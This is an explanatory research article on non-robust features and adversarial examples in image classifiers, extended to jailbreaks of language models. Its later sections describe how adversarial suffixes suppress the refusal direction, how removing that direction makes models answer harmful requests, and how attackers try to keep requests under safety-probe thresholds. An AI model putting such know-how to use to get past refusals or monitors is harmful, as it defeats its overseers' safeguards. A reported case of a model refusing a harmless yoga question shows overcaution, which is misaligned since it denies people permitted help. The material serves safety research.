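# Non-robust image features and what they teach about attacks on language models, reward models and probes

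## What non-robust features are and how they were found in images

Non-robust features are patterns in data that help a machine-learning model predict the right answer, but that a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can erase or reverse. The idea comes from research on image recognition, where a group at MIT used it in 2019 to explain why otherwise accurate classifiers give wrong answers when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. People have since found ways to fool language models and the learned systems that score and monitor them, but it is much less clear whether the same explanation holds for these systems.

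### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label, such as "panda", from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly agree with the labels on a large set of examples. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

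An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that labels a photograph x "panda" but gives a different label to a second photograph x̃, even though the two look identical to the eye and the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is very small.

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could alter a network's answer more or less at will. Examples built against one network also often fooled another that had a different number of layers or had trained on different images. Any theory of adversarial examples has to explain this effect, called transfer, because two networks would have little reason to share errors that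 arose by accident in each one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that simple linear classifiers have the same problem, although people had often read these results as a defect of deep networks in particular.

If an attacker replaces the panda with a bus, the classifier's label should change, so a new label doesn't reveal a flaw. The theory therefore limits the attacker to a perturbation set, written Δ, of changes that keep the correct answer, as people judge it, the same. For images, Δ is by convention usually a ball, meaning every change δ whose length ‖δ‖ is at most some small number ε. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that other researchers have used rotations, translations and smooth deformations, and that the right Δ depends on the domain.

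### Other learned functions with errors to find

Three other kinds of learned function matter for the comparison with images.

A language model is a network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to refuse harmful requests. Whether it refuses is a learned function of the prompt, so anyone who can try many prompts can search that function for errors. A jailbreak is any input, readable to people or not, that gets the model to do what it has learned to refuse.

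A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to start from an existing language model, collect human judgements on pairs of answers, and train the network to score the preferred answer higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry model the most common version. In it, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Developers then train a second model to earn high scores, which amounts to searching for high-scoring answers, including those that score high by mistake.

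For each token it reads, a language model computes a vector of numbers at every layer, and that vector is the token's activation at the layer. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that developers train on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest one as

(1/n) · Σ w·x_j

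where x_1 to x_n are the activations of the prompt's n tokens and w is a learned vector of weights; the probe raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now watch for cyberattack requests in Gemini, Google's model, and an attacker's task is to find wording that keeps a harmful request under the threshold.

### The 2019 definitions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they respond to patterns that predict the label. Before then, researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations. Some blamed the high number of dimensions in an image, and others blamed accidents of a finite training sample. On such views, the errors are often flaws in one set of trained weights, which the literature calls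 "bugs", and reflect no pattern in the data.

Their definitions assume two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so features are comparable. E stands for the average over the distribution of inputs and labels.

A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, that is, if for some ρ above zero

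E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change that Δ allows, that is, if for some γ above zero

E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0. It helps the classifier on unmodified inputs, but an attack can make its correlation with the label negative, and the classifier then does worse with the feature than without it.

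The second formula depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes, so a feature is robust only relative to that set. For example, a texture may survive every change in a ball of radius ε but not a blur, in which case it is non-robust if Δ includes blurring.

### Why ordinary training does not tell them apart

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights and reports the sign of the total:

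C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise a loss, a measure of how badly the answers fit the labels. The simplest loss Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[ y · ( b + Σ w_f · f(x) ) ]

Expanding this expression shows that each feature enters only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. Δ does not appear, so training treats a robust feature and a non-robust one the same if they are equally useful, and it will use any feature that lowers the loss.

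Adversarial training changes the quantity to minimise. Writing θ for the weights and L for the loss on a single example, it looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In practice, the procedure alternates between attacking the current model to find a near-worst δ for each training image (the inner maximum) and updating the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum). Ilyas and colleagues used seven gradient steps per attack. A weight on a fragile feature now increases the loss, because the attack reverses the feature and the weight then pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The method is slow, since every update needs fresh attacks, and it may need more data. With plenty of data, it also tends to lower accuracy on untouched images.

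Many weak features can together predict a label accurately, as a numerical example from Tsipras and colleagues shows. An input has 10,000 features, each drawn independently, given the label y, from a normal distribution with mean 0.03·y and variance 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a variance of only 1/10,000, so its standard deviation is 0.01 and its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time.

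Suppose an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.06. This is so small compared with a feature's standard deviation of 1 that no single feature looks any different. But if every feature shifts by 0.06 against the label, the mean of their average moves from 0.03·y to −0.03·y, while the spread stays the same. That mean is now three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the average has the correct sign in only 0.13% of cases.

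The full example also contains one sturdy feature, equal to +1 or −1, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 leaves it at 0.84. The average of the weak features, rescaled to unit variance, has a usefulness of about 0.95, and the attack takes it to about −0.95. On ordinary inputs the average is therefore the better predictor, and a training procedure that optimizes only accuracy will rely on it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on their data, any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses the sturdy feature alone scores 95% in both conditions. More data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself.

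The example also suggests why an attack on one model might transfer to another. Two classifiers trained on separate samples from this distribution will both rely on the weak features, so the same shift will fool both.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

That case was constructed, so Ilyas and colleagues used a learnability test to find out whether real photographs contain such features. They trained new networks on adversarial examples. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later explained the reasoning in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a classifier puts a large weight on some quantity that has no bearing on natural images. An attacker can control the classifier's answer by pushing that quantity up or down. A new network trained on the attacked images could learn to read the same quantity, but this wouldn't help it classify ordinary pictures. If the new network does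 well on ordinary pictures, the attack must have changed something that predicts the label there too.

They ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The restricted version pooled ImageNet's animal classes into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The construction had five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal training set.
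2. For each training image x with true label y, choose a target class t. The random version draws t uniformly from all the classes. The deterministic version takes the next class on the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer the target "dog".
3. Alter the image in 100 small gradient steps until the classifier favours t, keeping the length of the total change within ε. They set ε to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet.
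4. Store the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the stored images alone, by the ordinary method, and test it on the original, unaltered test images with their true labels.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

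Networks trained on the relabelled images nevertheless learned to classify. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, test accuracy was 95.3% with normal training, 63.3% with the random version and 43.7% with the deterministic version. On restricted ImageNet the three figures were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%. The ImageNet figures may look better than they are, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups, and a network that labelled every image "dog" could score somewhere near 58%. Nothing in the relabelled training sets would push a network towards doing that, but CIFAR-10 still gives clearer evidence because its ten classes are equal in size.

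The deterministic version has lower scores but is better evidence. With random targets, the attack can leave a weak correlation between visible features and the new labels, so some of the 63.3% may come from features a person would recognise. With deterministic targets, the visible features are consistently paired with the wrong label, so every picture labelled "deer" shows a cat. A network that learned from what people can see would label the test set's cats as deer, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. Ilyas and colleagues checked how often this happened by scoring the same network against labels shifted in the same way. Its predictions matched the shifted labels 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time.

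They also repeated the construction with an adversarially trained classifier in step 1. Small changes barely affect such a classifier's answers, so the altered images should contain little that predicts t apart from their visible content. As the theory requires, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, where cats are labelled "deer". Finally, they tested the random and deterministic versions on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers had collected to detect overfitting to the standard one. The two versions scored 55% and 44%, respectively.

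So ordinary attacks on ordinary image classifiers do alter useful patterns, but this doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs". Research has also moved on since the 2019 paper. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way that natural image features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from attacks that hit blind spots in one set of weights.

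### Removing the fragile features from the data

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should produce a more robust classifier with no change to the training method. Nobody can delete features from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network, assuming that the features it uses are mostly robust.

For each training image x they took a different image, chosen at random, and altered it by gradient descent until the robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers for it as for x. They stored the result with x's label. The features that the robust network uses should then predict the label as well as before, while anything left over from the random starting image should have no relation to it. They called the outcome a "robustified" training set. As a control they built a second set in the same way from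 an ordinary network. They trained fresh classifiers on each set by the ordinary method and attacked them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with these accuracies:

| Training images and method | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
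| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Classifiers trained on the two rebuilt sets have similar accuracy on unmodified images but very different accuracy under attack. Since the training method was the same for both, the difference must come from the images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no single part of standard training, such as the network design or the optimiser, fully explains the vulnerability, because the same training produces a fairly robust classifier when the images are different. That classifier remained fairly robust under stronger attacks of up to 2,500 gradient steps, with accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelling off at about 48%.

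Still, 48% is far below the 82% from adversarial training. Part of the gap arises because the rebuilt images are not quite like natural ones. On rebuilt test images, the same classifier kept 62% accuracy under attack. The experiment shows that the data contribute a great deal to the vulnerability, but it doesn't show how much other factors contribute.

### Learnability and transfer

If different networks learn similar fragile features from the same kind of data, then an attack that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in the others. Ilyas and colleagues looked for evidence of this across five network designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They built the deterministic relabelled set from a ResNet-50 and trained each design on it. They then measured how often adversarial examples made against the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of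 the same five designs.

Transferred attacks more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the relabelled images. This held even when an attack counted as a success only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label, rather than any wrong label.

Five points are weak evidence for a correlation, and one of them is the architecture used to produce the attacks. Better evidence came from a critic who deliberately built perturbations that would not transfer, and found that new networks trained on them learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues report that this case falls on the same trend line.

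Transfer alone does not show that a feature is fragile. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models transfer better than those made with standard models, and suggests that adversarial training moves models towards more meaningful features, which they have in common. Transfer is therefore evidence that two models share something, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it is a non-robust feature. The 2019 work used the learnability test for this.

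### Who decides which changes are small

Ilyas and colleagues close with an idealised case that they can solve exactly. The two classes are clouds of points with the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. The best classifier measures distance in each direction relative to the data's spread in that direction, while the attacker's budget limits the ordinary length of a change, whatever its direction. Suppose the clouds have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 0.1 along another. A push of length 0.5 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget along either axis, but it is a twentieth of a standard deviation on the wide axis and five standard deviations on the narrow one.

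They turn this into a formula. For an attacker who pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, with C large enough for the problem to have a solution, the extra loss from the attack is

Σ ( C·σ_i² / (C·σ_i² − 1) )² − d

where σ_i² is the variance along axis i and d is the number of axes. For a fixed total variance this is smallest when all the σ_i are equal, which is to say when the two rulers agree. The vulnerability measures how far they disagree. Adversarial training narrows the gap by making the classifier less sensitive along the narrow axes, even where those axes help it to tell the classes apart.

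People measure the size of an attacker's change by its plain length because two pictures a short distance apart look alike to them. Nothing in the data requires that measure. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". Classifiers use whatever predicts the label, and some of what predicts it is fragile under a "human-selected notion of similarity". Standard training gives ears and a tail no priority over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. If people want a classifier to ignore the faint pattern, they have to add that preference to the training, and in adversarial training they do so by choosing Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make.

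## Tests that separate shared features from flaws of a single model

The 2019 experiments showed that ordinary attacks on image classifiers alter patterns that help to predict the label. They did not establish how many adversarial examples work this way, or whether "feature" is the right word for what the attacks alter. This matters in practice because retraining may remove an error that belongs to one set of weights, but a fragile pattern in the data will probably cause errors in the next model too.

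Three months after the paper appeared, Distill published six comments on it, with replies from the MIT group. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first. Each independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extended the finding to medical images. The dispute is mostly about what the result means.

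### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built the perturbations that do not transfer. A standard attack on a classifier f lowers L(f, x, t), the loss for the attacker's target class t. Nakkiran suspected that such an attack does two things at once. If it is turning a dog into a plane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and it may also exploit quirks of f. To keep only the quirks, Nakkiran trained ten more networks, f_1 to f_10, on the same task from different random starting weights. The new attack lowered

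L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where y is the true label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one.

With changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, this attack fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the standard attack (99.6%). On a newly trained network not used in the construction, it produced the target label 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then ran the learnability test with deterministic targets. Networks trained on the standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% on the true labels, while those trained on the non-transferring examples scored 2.5%. The second group's predictions matched the shifted labels 75.9% of the time, because these networks had learned from the visible content of the pictures.

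Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile as it fitted the mislabelled images. Once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

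In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept both results but add that fixing such flaws will not end the vulnerability as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features.

Nakkiran's other objection is that every dataset has non-robust features under the 2019 definition. Any robust feature can be turned into a non-robust one by adding a term that is zero on natural images and very large just beside them. The new feature matches the old one on all the data, so it is equally useful, but a tiny change to an image can reverse it. The definition alone therefore cannot separate a property of the data from a property of the classifier.

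Goh made a similar point with a feature that mixes a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. If the attacks had flipped only the useless part, networks trained on the deterministic set would have learned to link the useful part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary images, but the networks did not fail. The case for the 2019 account therefore depends much more on the learnability test than on the definition.

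### What a new network learns from wrong labels

The learnability test also has problems. For example, faint traces of visible features can leak into the relabelled images when the targets are random.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten linear features that provably withstand changes of length 0.25. A classifier that used only these features, trained on the random version of the relabelled set, scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which looks like the figure for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total in the 2019 paper was 63.3%, so the leak may account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh suggests, although guessing alone would give 10%. When trained on the deterministic version, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the visible features point to the wrong label.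 Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%, then used it to label the 50,000 training images and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, which were unaltered but mislabelled, scored 49.7% on the true test set. Wallace also used a handwritten-digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

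Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which a new model recovers what an older model has learned by training on its answers. On this reading, the 2019 networks learned about the first classifier, and only indirectly about photographs. Language models show a related effect, called subliminal learning, when they pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated output.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own view. The first network may have called a horse a "frog" because the background was green. A new network then learns that green goes with frogs, which is true often enough to help on the test set. If the first network's errors came from patterns that predict nothing, the new network could distil nothing useful from them. They also point to Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. The labels of these examples agree with the first network's answers just as well,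 but new networks trained on them learned nothing about the true classes.

That is a good answer for photographs, but it fails in another of Wallace's demonstrations. Wallace assigned random labels to 32 random points in a square, trained a small network to fit them all, and trained a second network on adversarial examples made against the first. The second network got 23 of the original 32 labels right, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. Because the labels were random, the data contained no pattern to find, and the second network had recovered part of what the first had memorised. Learnability is therefore evidence of a real pattern only if researchers test the second model on examples that the first never saw, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

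### Features that help only one kind of training

All of these networks learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The researchers used each method to train networks on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from either a robust classifier or an ordinary one. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images.

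The lowest score across the three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for images rebuilt from the robust classifier and 0.307 for images rebuilt from the ordinary classifier, even though supervised training did well on the latter. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNet-50s, but they transferred well between three network designs trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of training.

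Part of the drop may come from how the images were made. Each one still looks like the unrelated picture it started from. Training without labels encourages a network to represent that picture, but does little to make it represent a faint pattern that matches the label. The pattern is still useful in the 2019 sense, which requires only a correlation with the label. But the result means that two networks may share a fragile feature because they had the same training objective, and that a network with a different objective may not use it.

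### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, rather than statistical accidents of the dataset, even though they look like noise when an attack adds them to a picture. For example, a network might identify dogs partly by the texture of the nose. That texture is a real part of a dog and predicts the label "dog", but a tiny change to the picture can erase or imitate it.

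They trained a network on the deterministic relabelled set, so that any visible pattern it learned would point to the wrong class. They then tested it on images rebuilt from robust classifiers, where only robust features should predict the label. If fragile and robust features were unrelated, the network should have scored below chance. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 21.8% and 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. The margin over chance is small on CIFAR-10. It is larger on ImageNet if chance is one in nine, but that baseline is too low if dogs are as common in the test set as they were in 2019. The experiment supports some overlap between the two kinds of feature but doesn't show how much.

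### Interference between stored features

Another explanation starts from how networks store what they learn. A layer that computes d numbers has only d directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more than d features if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length one, the network's reading of feature j is

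a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over every i other than j

The sum is interference from other features. On ordinary inputs most of the a_i are zero, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that each overlap a little with the target, until the sum is large enough to change the answer. The perturbation looks like noise because these features have nothing in common except that overlap.

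Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models that compress 100 features into 20 internal numbers. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 they used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These try to split activations into separate features and then rebuild them, and the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. This fits the theory, but they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. To explain the learnability result, they suggest that an attack activates combinations of circuits that are useful on ordinary images, so a new network can learn from them.

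*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which the true class could be computed after any change to the input. Each input number was evidence for one class, and the network had to identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer numbers than there were classes. Attacks found by gradient search matched those predicted from the overlaps between the compressed features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had one internal number per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

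The transfer result matters for the other theories too. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. The networks were vulnerable to the same attacks because they had compressed the same data in the same way. The inputs contained no faint predictive pattern that could explain the transfer instead.

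It is less clear how much of ordinary classifiers' vulnerability superposition explains. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted the structure of attacks well when the network had to represent the ten classes with two numbers (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten numbers (0.16). Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, and say that other causes may matter more elsewhere.

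### Measuring what an attack relies on

If both shared features and single-model flaws exist, it is useful to know how often attacks exploit each. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues score each adversarial example in four steps.

1. Attack one network, turning an image x into x′, and keep x′ only if the network's answer changes.
2. Train four more networks with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights, and average their output probabilities.
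3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, between the average output for x and the average output for x′.
4. Divide by the typical distance between two unaltered images, one from the class of x and one from the attacker's target class.

A score near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' output about as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means their output hardly changed, so the attack probably exploited a flaw in the first network.

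They compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w whose loss stays low when the weights themselves shift a little:

min over w of E[ max over ‖ε‖ < ρ of L(w + ε, x, y) ]

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10. A dash means that they gave no figure.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
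|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, the weakest attacks mostly exploited flaws specific to one network, while at 8/255 almost all attacks altered features that the other networks also used. The exact share depends on the cutoff, and at 1/255 only 23.1% of successful attacks scored below 0.01. But the trend is the same at each cutoff, which suggests that exploiting a flaw often takes a smaller change than reversing a feature does.

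Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation removes many flaws but leaves the fragile shared features about as fragile as ordinary training does. The share of flaws fell, and accuracy under the weakest attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the smallest change that would move the shared features averaged 0.013 per pixel value, the same as with ordinary training, compared with 0.051 with adversarial training. These results contradict other researchers' earlier proposal that the method helps because it makes networks learn more robust features.

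The same measurements help to explain why the "robustified" images of 2019 protect a classifier so poorly. Crawford and colleagues repeated that experiment with attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The total length of such a change can reach about 1.7, against 0.5 in the original. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, while a network trained in the ordinary way on robustified images kept 2.0%. Most of the successful attacks on the second network altered shared features, since only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10. So even if robustified images do nothing about flaws, that cannot be the main reason they protect so poorly. The network had apparently learned fragile features again from images meant to contain only robust ones. Springer and colleagues argue that robust patterns have fragile parts, which would explain this result, because ordinary training is free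 to use those parts.

### Three tests for any learned classifier

These experiments suggest three tests that do not depend on pixels. The tests apply to any learned classifier, as long as someone can say which input changes leave the correct answer the same.

The learnability test trains a new model on the relabelled attacks. If that model does well on ordinary data, the attacks altered something that predicts the label. This conclusion can be wrong if the targets are random and visible features leak in, or if the ordinary data include examples that the first model memorised. Failure is harder to interpret because the new model may have learned an easier pattern that conflicts with the one the attack altered. Even with standard adversarial examples, Nakkiran's new networks matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones (23.7%). A model with a different training objective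 may also not use a pattern that the first model relied on.

The transfer test checks whether an attack on one model also works on independently trained models. If it does, the error is probably not an accident of one set of weights. But the models may share a fragile feature, share a meaningful feature, or have compressed similar data in a similar way. The score of Crawford and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations because it also measures transfer. Transfer between models that started from the same trained weights is weak evidence because those models are not independent. A failed transfer does not prove that the error is a flaw of a single model. For example, many small parts of a dog predict "dog", and two networks may have learned different ones.

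The third test is whether the error survives harmless changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts to attacked images. The standard adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the true label. An error that persists is more likely to involve a feature than one that disappears this easily, which may well be a flaw of one model. The contrast is so sharp partly because the network had trained on these same changes, which pushes it towards features that survive them.

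With other changes, useful features can fail the test too. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,002 unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified correctly and an adversarially trained one did not, presumably because the ordinary network was using fragile features. Filtering out fine detail reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on these photographs from 100% to 23.7%. The paper also examined 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group, but others replaced them and the group's size hardly changed. A harmless change can therefore remove one error while the model still makes about as many errors of the same kind.

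## How adversarial suffixes and readable jailbreaks suppress refusal

Applying these tests to language models requires a perturbation set for text. An adversarial suffix is a string, often unreadable, that an attacker appends to a request the model would otherwise refuse. Attackers find these suffixes by automated search over tokens. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the suffix, so the perturbation set cannot be limited to tiny changes. But the suffix leaves the meaning of the request unchanged. If someone asks for help with a crime and adds a line of gibberish, people would still want the model to refuse, so the suffix belongs in the set.

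It is harder to say whether readable jailbreaks belong there. Presenting a request as a scene in a novel may leave it unchanged or turn it into a different request that the model should answer. Researchers mostly deal with this by judging the reply. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, count an attack as successful only if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original harmful request.

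### The refusal direction

Much of the research on jailbreaks relies on a vector called the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the reply. For each layer and each of these tokens they computed

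r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

and kept the r that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether this vector affects behaviour by changing the activations while the models were running. Removing the component along r from every activation made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The name "refusal direction" describes this effect, but Arditi and colleagues say that the vector may represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Researchers still compute it in much the same way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does so for two newer models by comparing prompts that each model refused with prompts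 that it answered.

A single direction does not account for all refusals, however. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 groups of prompts, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. For harmful requests, then, a single direction is a good measure of how close a model is to refusing.

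### From the suffix to the end of the prompt

Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to trace what a suffix does inside Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At each layer they measured how closely the last token's activation aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions.

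They then looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that add most to the refusal direction normally read from the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, these heads read mainly from it instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

That result came from one suffix on one small model. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested 1,200 suffixes, each built for a single request, on 741 requests to Gemma 2 2B. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. To find how the suffixes act, they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens at the end of the prompt in 1,000 successful attacks, and almost all the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from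 the suffix to the opening words of the reply stopped the attacks only occasionally.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction. For 300 requests, they paired a failed attack with a successful one and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the success into the failure. This made the failed attack work in most cases, so the decisive change usually happens before the model writes its first word.

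To measure how much each part of a prompt contributes at that point, let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and let Y_T be the portion that comes from a stretch of text T. The share of T is

(Y_T · Y) / ‖Y‖²

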